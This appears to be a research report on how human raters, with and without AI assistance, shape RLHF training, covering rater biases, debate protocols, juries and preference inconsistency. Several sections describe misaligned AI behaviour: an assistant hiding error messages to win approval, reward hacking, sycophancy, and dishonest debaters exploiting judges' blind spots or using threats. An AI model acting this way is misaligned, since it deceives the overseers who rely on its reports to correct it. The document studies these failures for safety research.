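# Human feedback with AI assistance: how people's responses affect alignment training

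## How human judgement trains AI, and where AI assistance enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers mostly apply it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to write from a very large body of text. It is one of the main tools of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers rely on human judgement because nobody can write down rules that define a good answer to every question. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it. So developers collect people's reactions to specific answers and train a model to generalise from them.

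The people who give those reactions increasingly have an AI to help them. The help can make their judgements more accurate, but it can also change them in ways nobody intended. How much people's responses to the help affect the finished model is mostly an empirical question, and asking it properly requires understanding how human judgements shape a model during training.

### From a comparison to a trained model

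Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good responses so that it follows instructions. A rater, someone whose job is to evaluate AI outputs, then reads a prompt and two of the model's answers and picks the better one. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the datasets open to analysis typically contain the prompt, the answers and the choice, often with a timestamp. They usually don't include how long the rater had been working or what the rater had read beforehand.

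A second model, the reward model, turns these choices into scores. It assigns a number r to every answer, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, links the numbers to the choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. Fitting works in reverse, from choices to scores, so a 73 to 27 split in the data pushes the two scores about one point apart. For each recorded choice, the fitting procedure adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. At the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 when a rater picked A and 1.31 when a rater picked B. The procedure adjusts the scores until the total penalty is as small as possible. It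 gives the same weight to a choice made for a good reason as to one made out of tiredness.

In the last stage, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point by discouraging large changes in its output probabilities. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result in closed form: each answer's new probability is its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A larger β makes training push harder towards high scores.

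Training can turn a small preference among raters into a much larger one in the model. Suppose 55 raters in 100 prefer A to B, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2, and the starting model produces A and B equally often. With β at 5, the optimal trained model gives A 73% of the time. With β at 20, it gives A 98% of the time. Actual training only approximates this optimum, but it shifts the model in the same direction. Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can become large after optimisation.

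*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which developers update the preference data and the reward models. A habit that raters share can therefore enter training more than once.

### Where an AI can help the rater

AI assistance enters most directly at the rater's comparison. For example, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built an assistant for people who check whether single sentences from a chatbot are accurate. The assistant splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and measured confidence as the share of remaining runs that gave the most common verdict. Because the output has separate parts, the researchers could show raters some parts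 and hide others.

Other forms of help exist beside these, and they differ mainly in how much of the judging they leave to the person.

| Form of help | What the rater receives | What the rater still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Queries, links and snippets | Find what matters and judge it |
| Evidence | Quotations selected from sources | Weigh the quotations |
| Critique | A list of flaws in the answer | Check that each flaw is real and look for others |
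| Reasoning | A claim-by-claim explanation | Follow the steps and find any mistake |
| Verdict | A label such as "inaccurate", sometimes with a confidence figure | Decide whether to accept it |
| Consultancy | One AI's argument for one answer | Find the holes without an opponent's help |
| Debate | Two AIs' arguments for opposing answers | Decide which side is right |

None of these is inherently safe. An accurate quotation can still come from a poor source. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the models also reported flaws that did not exist.

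Debate's promise depends on how the two sides respond to each other. Irving and Askell (2019) illustrate this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* with the choice of a holiday. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can still follow the exchange and decide. The hope is that one AI will answer the other's false claim with a rebuttal the judge can check, so that honest argument becomes the winning strategy and AIs trained to win debates learn to argue honestly.

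An AI can also rate some items in place of people. In what Jain and colleagues call hybridisation, the AI's rating is used wherever its confidence is high, and people rate the rest. This reduces the number of human judgements, but the items left for people are those the AI was less confident about, where its advice is also most likely to be wrong.

### How raters can go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to neglect contrary information. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Bias in the Loop*. They gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions, each with a value that was correct "according to the AI", and asked whether the value was right. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more wrong values than those with a favourable view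 of it and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more values that were right.

This is consistent with automation bias but does not isolate it. Every worker saw a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how many errors the same people would have missed without one. In addition, fewer than half of the workers had answered the survey on attitudes. The difficulty of the errors also explains a good deal. Workers caught 82% of the errors that were garbled digits but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

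Researchers need an unassisted comparison group to distinguish errors caused by misplaced trust from errors caused by difficult items, and Jain and colleagues include this comparison in their definitions. Over-reliance means doing worse with an assistant than without it on items the assistant gets wrong. Under-reliance means still answering wrongly on items the assistant gets right, and the same rater can show both.

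Anchoring is the pull of whatever suggestion comes first, regardless of who or what made it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label 200 excerpts from community conversations about vaccine decisions in New York, with five people per excerpt. When workers had no AI help, the majority chose 40% of the labels that the language model GPT-4 had assigned. Other workers who saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions chose 81 to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. One version did not disclose that the suggestions came from an AI, so a special trust in machines is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

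The labels were matters of interpretation, so the shift does not necessarily mean that people made more errors. But developers use human judgements to test models as well as to train them, and the shift made the test much easier for GPT-4, the model that had supplied the suggestions. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the answer key, GPT-4's measured performance rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

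Confirmation bias is people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe. Suppose a rater who is convinced that a certain diet works has to compare two answers about it, and an assistant supplies three studies for the diet and three against. The rater accepts the supportive studies as sound and looks for faults in the others, so the balanced evidence strengthens the original opinion. Because more evidence does not correct this bias, it is a particular worry for methods that work by supplying arguments.

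Raters can tire and label less consistently even without an AI assistant. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement among the three fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two of them also drifted into longer runs of the same label, which the researchers call autopilot. Fatigue is only one possible cause. Agreement was most closely related to how far apart in time the students had labelled the same tweet, and the later batches coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. If a tired rater has an AI assistant, accepting whatever it proposes is even easier than repeating a label.

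Sycophancy, unlike the tendencies above, is a fault of the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as affirming a user's stated or implied belief even when this conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgement. For example, a user might write that antibiotics will clear up a cold and ask for a dosage. One answer agrees, and the other explains that antibiotics do nothing against viruses. If raters reward the agreeable answer a little too often, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. There is some evidence that raters favour agreement. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, examined existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. An AI assistant that helps raters may agree with them too if it was trained in the same way.

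*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adds other faults to this list, including the effect of how a question is framed and the neglect of long-term consequences. All these faults push many raters in the same direction, which matters for training.

### What it means for training to depend on people's responses

In this report, "training depends on how people respond" means that the trained model would be different if the same raters reacted differently to the same assistance. This comparison keeps the prompts, answers and assistance fixed and varies only the raters' reactions. An assistant with better evidence will also change the model, but that effect is due to the change in assistance.

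Suppose answer A is correct, answer B is wrong, and an AI assistant mistakenly argues for B. If raters check the argument and find the error, 73 in 100 choose A, and the reward model scores A one point higher than B. With β at 5, a model that initially gave both answers equally often gives A 99% of the time after training. If the same raters defer to the assistant and only 27 in 100 choose A, the score gap reverses and the model gives B 99% of the time. A real reward model pools many comparisons, so one bad item would rarely change the model's behaviour, but a tendency that recurs across similar items could.

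AI assistance can lead raters to a wrong answer on a question that unassisted raters get right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a yes-or-no item that three unassisted raters all correctly answered "no". Three other raters, who had AI assistance, all answered "yes", though with less confidence than the unassisted group. The paper selected this item as one of two where assistance went wrong, so we can't infer from it how common such reversals are.

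Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a notation for how an answer's score depends on the rater's state. The ordinary formula gives an answer A one score, r(A). They replace it with r(A | s), where s is the rater's state, and the reward model then learns from an average over the states the raters happened to be in. They have stress in mind, and they present its effect as a hypothesis to audit, without data showing that it occurs. The notation can also describe AI assistance if s stands for how a rater responds to the help, and the question is then how much the average changes with s.

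### Irving and Askell's claim

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that safety researchers were neglecting the human half of this process. Most experiments at the time used video games, robotics or gridworlds (very small simulated environments). Irving and Askell thought problems on the human side might appear only in realistic tasks, such as discussing a value-laden question in ordinary language. If so, a method could pass every test researchers were able to run and still fail in real use.

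Their reason is that hard questions expose human weaknesses that simple ones do not. Judging whether an injury counts as medical malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law, and few raters have both. Hard questions also mix facts and values, so a rater cannot judge the two separately. OpenAI's summary, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), mentions that people's judgement of how wrong an action is can vary with whether the question includes the word "morally", an effect that a gridworld experiment would not reveal.

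They had a little informal experience with debate. In one game, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. In a debate between experts in theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. In a later debate the judge could ask questions, and everyone who judged it picked the honest side. Two or three trials prove very little, but they illustrate the claim, because the picture game left no room for such a misunderstanding.

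Irving and Askell expected AI answers to become harder to judge as systems grow more capable. People will give more advanced systems more consequential work, in medicine or public policy for instance. Judging such work takes more reasoning and calls for more complicated ways of involving people. More capable systems may also produce plausible answers that are wrong in ways that are hard to see, even without any intention to deceive. A system that learns only from human approval may have no standard of truth other than which answers people call best, so training won't correct flaws that raters reliably miss. Irving and Askell thought debate might help or make things worse, depending on whether the judges were good enough to begin with.

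The claim is hedged. Simple tasks do reveal some human problems, as they did when Beck and colleagues had workers simply read numbers from a table. It is unclear whether such tasks reveal the important problems, and whether they show roughly how large those problems are. Irving and Askell also saw reasons for optimism, since developers can train judges, select better ones, or have AI systems decline questions that people judge badly.

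Models in 2019 could not hold a debate in natural language, so researchers proposed that people play the AIs' part in experiments. Models can now do so, and Jain and colleagues included a short form of debate among their experiments, in which a model argued for opposite verdicts and paid raters acted as judges.

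## What theory predicts when raters make systematic errors

Some of raters' errors are random, such as misclicks and guesses, and have nothing to do with what the answer contains. Others are systematic and recur whenever an answer has a certain feature, such as a confident tone or a respectable-looking citation. With enough ratings, random errors mostly cancel, but systematic errors remain, and a model trained for high approval will produce more of the features that trigger them.

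### Why random errors mostly average out

Suppose 90% of raters approve a correct answer and 85% approve a persuasive wrong one. If developers collect 100 ratings of each, chance will typically shift the measured gap by about five points, as much as the true gap, and the wrong answer will get more approvals about one time in eight. With 10,000 ratings of each, the typical error falls to half a point, and the correct answer practically always gets more approvals.

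Carelessness does little harm in this calculation. If raters flip a coin for a tenth of their ratings, the two approval figures become 86% and 81.5%. The gap narrows from 5 points to 4.5, but the order stays the same. Uniform generosity does no harm, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, and only the gaps affect training.

Random rating errors do not fully average out in practice because developers have few ratings of unusual answers. If training searches through many such answers for the highest score, it will tend to find some whose scores are too high by chance. New ratings of those answers correct the mistake.

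New ratings do not correct a systematic error. If 85% of raters approve a persuasive wrong answer and 80% approve the correct one, collecting more ratings only strengthens the evidence that raters prefer the wrong one.

Whether an error is random or systematic can depend on how people respond to AI assistance. Tired raters add noise if they click at random, but if they accept whatever the assistant proposes, they copy its mistakes. When one assistant serves thousands of raters, the same mistake enters thousands of ratings. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's labelling experiment, GPT-4's suggestions made separate workers' labels more alike.

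### A worked example of optimisation

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers easy and hard questions, and each answer is correct, obviously wrong or persuasively wrong. An answer's score is its approval, the share of raters who accept it as correct. Training follows the ideal formula given by Halpern and colleagues, with β at 10:

share after training ∝ share before training × e^(approval / 0.1)

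| Task | Type of answer | Share before | Approval | e^(approval / 0.1) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Correct | 70% | 0.90 | 8,103 | 96% |
| Easy | Obviously wrong | 25% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0% |
| Easy | Persuasively wrong | 5% | 0.85 | 4,915 | 4% |
| Hard | Correct | 20% | 0.80 | 2,981 | 38% |
| Hard | Obviously wrong | 60% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0% |
| Hard | Persuasively wrong | 20% | 0.85 | 4,915 | 62% |

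For the hard task, multiplying each starting share by its weight gives 596 for correct answers, 4 for obviously wrong ones and 983 for persuasively wrong ones. These add up to 1,584 before rounding, and dividing 596 by that total gives the 38%.

Training works well on the easy task because the model rarely produces persuasive wrong answers to begin with and raters prefer correct ones, even if only slightly. Replacing a tenth of the ratings with coin flips would leave the share of correct answers at 96%.

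On the hard task, training raises mean approval from 0.45 to 0.83, but the share of correct answers rises only from 20% to 38%. A developer who could see only approval would conclude that training had nearly solved the task. The false approval rate, meaning the share of incorrect outputs that a rater accepts as correct, rises from 36% to 85%. This happens even though raters are as careful as before, because the model now makes fewer of the mistakes they catch.

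On the hard task, the share of the trained model's answers that are correct falls with more optimisation, from 41% at β = 5 to 27% at β = 20 and 8% at β = 50. Mean approval keeps rising over the same range, from 0.79 to 0.85. Getting the most correct answers therefore takes much less training than getting the most approval, and developers cannot tell from approval alone when to stop.

The outcome also depends heavily on how raters react to persuasion. If they approved persuasive wrong answers to hard questions 75% of the time instead of 85%, the original β of 10 would give 62% correct answers instead of 38%. An AI assistant could produce this improvement by helping raters find the flaws, but it would have the opposite effect if it made wrong answers more convincing.

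The example ignores that approval varies within each type of answer and that a model may find types of answer nobody had listed. The pattern occurs in practice, at least with AI judges. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training in which the judge's reward kept rising through reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly.

### The threshold model

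In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that could help or harm, depending on the judge. A strong judge can follow reasoning they could never have produced, and will set a bias aside once a debater points it out. Honest debaters win before such a judge, so training makes the AIs more honest. A judge with severe confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear why it misleads, and AIs trained with this judge learn to supply such evidence. If this simple model is right, debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold.

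Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had suggested a threshold slightly earlier, in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the paper that proposed the method. They compared debate to a result in computational complexity theory, in which a judge who can check only a short final step can still settle an enormously long problem if both debaters play perfectly. They argued that once judges perform above some level, only capacity limits what debate can achieve in practice.

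They also described how a judge might pick the wrong winner. Suppose Alice, one of the debating AIs, opens with a false statement that the human already believes. Her opponent, Bob, has to refute it, but a single debate follows only one line of argument, and his refutation may rest on a premise that both AIs accept and the human does not. Bob then loses even though he is right. He might have won with a different argument, but to choose it he would have needed to know which premises this judge accepts.

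Irving and Askell call the threshold model "only intuition" and give reasons it could fail. The region between clear success and clear failure could be so large that most people are in it, and debate would sometimes help them and sometimes mislead them. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even very good judges would be inadequate for many of them. High average accuracy would then give little assurance about any particular question.

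There may also be no sharp threshold. A later theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), leaves open how far debate "fails gracefully" as a judge departs from the ideal. Under graceful failure, a slightly biased judge would produce slightly worse results, and developers could improve the results step by step. The paper notes that debate could also fail less gracefully if debaters found the equivalent of a software bug in the human judge, or swayed the judge with bribes and threats. These could work even if the debaters were unable to carry them out, as long as the judge believed they could.

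*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) restates the threshold idea in a milder form, in which debate usefully amplifies a judge's capabilities only once the judge reaches a minimum level. Irving and Askell's version is more worrying because it also predicts that debate amplifies the errors of a judge below that level. Developers would then train a worse model than they would have without debate, whereas if debate merely failed to help, they would only waste some effort.

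### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even raters who reason sensibly can make systematic errors, because they cannot see everything the AI did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The rater sees the log, but if it shows nothing, the rater can't tell whether the assistant never attempted an installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

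In their model the rater forms a belief about what might have happened, and rates the AI's work by its expected value under that belief:

apparent value = sum, over everything that might have happened, of (rater's belief in it) × (its true value)

In a hypothetical example, an untouched system is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and one with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user will take longer to repair it. A trusting rater who sees a silent log believes there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2. After a failed installation, the rater therefore scores the assistant higher if it hides the error (−1.2) than if it shows it (−5), so training rewards hiding errors.

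A suspicious rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90% values the same silent log at −5.4. This rater scores hiding the error lower than showing it, so training discourages hiding it. The two options score equally when the rater puts the chance at about 83%. The two cases differ only in how the rater interprets silence, and that difference reverses what the model learns.

A suspicious rater also assigns a value of −5.4 when the assistant rightly left the system alone. Suppose the assistant can write a long log proving that it changed nothing, and the clutter makes the true value −2. The rater prefers the log to silence, so training teaches the assistant to produce long logs that nobody needs.

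Lang and colleagues define these failures by comparing apparent with true value. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. They then compare the behaviour that RLHF selects with the behaviour that would truly be best:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the AI's apparent performance is higher and so is the average overestimation error. The hidden error message is an example. The definition concerns the result and does not require any intention to deceive.
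- **Overjustification** means that the average underestimation error is lower but the AI has sacrificed true performance to achieve this, as with the unnecessary logs.

Their main theorem is that when RLHF selects behaviour that isn't truly the best, that behaviour must show at least one of these failures. Apparent performance minus true performance always equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Switching from the truly best behaviour to the behaviour that looks best lowers true performance without lowering apparent performance. The difference between the two therefore grows, which requires overestimation to rise, underestimation to fall, or both.

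The same arithmetic applies to the hard task in the worked example. A model that always answered correctly would have a true score of 1 and an approval of 0.80. A model optimized without limit for approval would always give persuasive wrong answers, which would raise approval by only 0.05, to 0.85, and reduce the true score to 0. Average overestimation would rise from 0 to 0.85, and average underestimation would fall from 0.20 to 0.

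The theorem assumes that the log depends in a fixed way on what happened and that the developers have unlimited comparisons. It also assumes a single rater, whose values never change and who has no moods or fatigue. This rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to expected values. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not choose like this, but they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem also requires that the rater not know how the AI tends to behave. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the AI behaves and how its environment works could give correct feedback on average without looking at any log. The problem in the model therefore comes from missing information that the rater's beliefs do not make up for.

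Developers could try to correct for those beliefs. If they knew exactly how a rater interprets each log, they could try to infer the rater's true values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes succeeds completely and sometimes leaves an ambiguity that no amount of data removes. In the installation example, the trusting rater's −1.2 for a silent log is consistent with valuing an untouched system at 0 and a hidden failure at −6, but also with valuing an untouched system at −1.5 and a hidden failure at 0. Developers therefore cannot tell from ratings of silent logs alone whether the rater minds hidden failures. They also have no realistic way to write down a person's beliefs about every possible log, so the result is mainly a guide to further research.

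The analysis assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world and not directly on the AI's actions, so it leaves out the form of AI assistance that matters most here. Lang and colleagues set aside cases such as an AI that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that it is growing. An assistant that summarises a log for a rater also directly affects what the rater sees. A truthful summary would bring the apparent value closer to the true one, and a false summary would move it further away, but the theorem does not establish which kind training would encourage.

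### Judge hacking in recursive debate

Debate may help when a judge is missing information, because an opponent can point out whatever the other side has hidden. But the judge may still rule wrongly on the point. Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examined it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

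In a recursive debate, the AIs break a hard problem into simpler subproblems, so the judge does not have to work through all of it. One known weakness is that a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that the honest opponent cannot locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this. Judge hacking remains a problem even if the honest debater finds the flaw, because the judge may not recognise it.

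A judge's systematic errors can help a dishonest debater more than random ones. Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 small claims and the judge is right 99% of the time. If the errors are random, the judge has a 1% chance of being wrong about each claim, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by steering the debate towards a particular claim. If the judge is always wrong about the same ten claims, the average accuracy is still 99%, but a debater who can steer the debate to one of those ten wins every time.

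According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue that a protocol must withstand the worst claims an adversary could reach. Good average performance on claims that researchers chose in advance does not show that it can. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments, where the AIs defended fixed statements and could not search for a judge's weak points.

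As a remedy, Voudouris and colleagues propose a jury of several judges who decide the outcome by vote. The jurors should be diverse so that an argument that fools one will not fool the rest. Suppose three jurors each have ten blind spots among the 1,000 claims. If the blind spots are unrelated, on average only 0.3 of the claims fool two or more jurors, so most such juries have no claim that a dishonest debater can exploit. If the jurors share the same ten blind spots, a dishonest debater can still exploit all ten.

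Even a diverse jury offers limited protection against an adversary that can search enough claims. If a debate could end on any of a million claims and each of three jurors had unrelated blind spots on 1% of them, a majority would misjudge about 300. Adding jurors would reduce that number, as long as their blind spots were also unrelated.

Voudouris and colleagues leave open how diverse such a jury needs to be, how to use jurors' confidence in their verdicts, whether jurors should talk before voting, and whether people and AIs should serve together. Carro and colleagues tried several designs and found mixed results. Voting worked better than discussion for human judges.

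### Why shared errors defeat a majority vote

The case for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose n jurors, an odd number, choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, meaning that one juror's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance that the majority is right is:

P(majority right) = sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

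C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k jurors are right. With three jurors who each have a probability p = 0.6 of being right, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ (all three right) plus 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 (exactly two right), or 0.648. Adding jurors moves this probability toward 1 if p is above one half and toward 0 if p is below it. Irving and Askell point out that a majority vote can therefore amplify weakly bad judgement as well as weakly good judgement. This is the simplest form of a threshold model, with the threshold at one half.

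The assumption that jurors err independently fails when they share a bias. Suppose two thirds of questions are ordinary, and each juror gets them right 80% of the time. The remaining third contain a trap, such as a fallacy that most people find convincing, and each juror gets them right only 20% of the time. Average accuracy is still 60%, but the jurors now tend to be wrong on the same questions, even though they never speak to each other.

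| Jurors | Independent errors, p = 0.6 | Independent errors, p = 0.4 | Mixed questions, average p = 0.6 | Trap questions only, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 63% | 10% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 66% | 1% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 67% | 0% |

When jurors share the same errors, the jury can't get more than two thirds of the questions right, however many people join it. Adding jurors pushes its accuracy toward 100% on ordinary questions but toward zero on trap questions. It also makes the wrong verdicts look trustworthy, because a large majority supports them. An AI that can choose its questions or arguments will favor the ones that trigger these shared errors.

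Averaging several raters' judgments has the same weakness in RLHF. In the hard task above, a majority vote among three independent raters would raise approval of persuasively wrong answers from 85% to 94% and approval of correct answers from 80% to 90%. The trained model would answer correctly 39% of the time instead of 38%.

Researchers measure how much jurors' errors overlap with a correlation that is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when jurors always err on the same items. In the mixed example it is 0.33. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in juries made of copies of a single AI model. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-member AI juries beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an AI jury repeated 82 of 83 confident errors that another AI judge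 had made. Copies of a model have more in common than people do, so human jurors may well err more independently than these AI juries. If they all consult the same AI assistant, they will lose some of that independence.

The theory of debate relies on a similar assumption. The guarantee for Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol holds only when an argument is stable, and one way to make it stable is to take a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence for each claim. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post, notes that the protocol has no way to verify this independence, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed as an open problem. Ten articles that all repeat one faulty study would count as ten pieces of evidence. The post's author does not work on debate protocols and had not had the analysis checked by anyone who does, so the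 post's own calculations need more caution than the open problem.

### Where real people stand

None of these models predicts how large people's errors are. The worked example requires approval rates, and changing one rate by ten points moved the correct share from 38% to 62%. Lang and colleagues' model requires people's beliefs about what they cannot see. The jury theorem requires the errors people share, and the threshold model requires a threshold for judges' ability and a measure of that ability.

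General psychology gives reasons for concern but few of the relevant numbers. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites earlier research in which even trained judges showed anchoring, hindsight bias (seeing an outcome as predictable after learning it) and errors in statistical reasoning, so training evidently does not remove such biases. These findings don't establish how often a debater can exploit the biases, or how often an honest opponent can undo the damage.

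Selection and practice may also affect how well people judge. Irving and Askell point to the Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs forecast world events much better than their peers and kept doing so for years. Brief training in probability improved forecasters in general, and the benefit was still measurable one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges" of debate in a similar way. But forecasting skill might not carry over to judging debates, because forecasters don't normally face an opponent who is learning how to mislead them.

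It is not always clear what counts as an error. For questions about values, Irving and Askell suggest comparing a person's answer with the one they would give if they knew everything relevant, had unlimited time and had learned of their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell admit that it may not be well defined for actual people, so some of the "true values" in these formulas may have no definite size.

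When a question has a definite answer, researchers can measure a judge's errors only if they know that answer independently. But developers want debate mainly for questions on which they have no other source of truth, since they could train directly on such a source without a judge. Irving and Askell therefore proposed starting with questions that the experimenters can answer and the judges cannot. Such experiments can show which side of the threshold people are on for those questions. Applying the result to questions nobody can check also requires assuming that judges' ability carries over, and the threshold may well be higher there.

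## What labelling records and deployed products show

Labelling records rarely include an answer key, so researchers usually cannot count raters' errors. But they can check whether a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item twice. If someone scores a chatbot's reply 90 on one day and 20 on another, at least one of those scores does not reflect a settled opinion of the reply.

### How steady raters' judgements are

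Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ran this check on two public datasets, PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often only weakly related. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

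Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a real preference. Researchers can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of two answers, or compare a rater's scores on different items that involve the same value. Most preference datasets contain no repeated items, so the team chose PRISM and PluriHarms, where the same people had rated very similar material more than once.

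The researchers counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. By that standard, raters contradicted themselves on 20% of 683 closely matched pairs in PRISM and on 36% of 673 looser matches in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted, since a much larger pool in the paper's appendix gives 55%.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. One rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers could think of no preference that would explain the scores in this case and 24 others. Another 14 cases involved replies that people could reasonably judge in two ways. For example, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which might seem balanced or evasive. In four cases, the rater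 seemed not to have read the reply. The researchers sorted the cases using their own judgement. They had also selected the 44 cases for their large score gaps, so the cases illustrate kinds of inconsistency but not how common it is.

The rewording test used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that made the same request in different words.

| Subject of the pair | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
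|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The last two pairs have equally bad results in the right-hand column but would affect training differently. When the wording of the security prompts changed, some raters' scores rose and others' fell, so the averages were almost equal. More ratings would remove this kind of error. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points when the wording changed, and a reward model would learn to treat the second wording as less harmful however many people rated it. With only three pairs, and one researcher deciding that they were equivalent, nobody can say which pattern is typical.

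### What happens when developers filter out inconsistent raters

An obvious remedy is to drop the least consistent people. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at what this would do to harm ratings in PluriHarms. Three language models first sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, the researchers then calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

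A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how widely the person's scores varied, while a low ratio means that the person gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Most raters had a ratio below 1.

Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Removing the inconsistent raters raised the average score and changed the majority verdict (harmful or not harmful) on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness, and that treating all raters alike gives unstable judgements too much weight.

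A weakness in the ratio could alone produce some of this result. For example, a set of six prompts might have three about self-harm and three about fraud. One rater scores every self-harm prompt 90 and every fraud prompt 10. That rater's ratio is 0 because the scores don't vary within a theme. Another rater reads more closely and, in each theme, gives 90 to the prompt that asks for instructions, 50 to the ambiguous one and 10 to the one that asks how to get help. That rater's ratio is about 1.25, which is worse than random, so the filter removes the better judge if the prompts really do differ.

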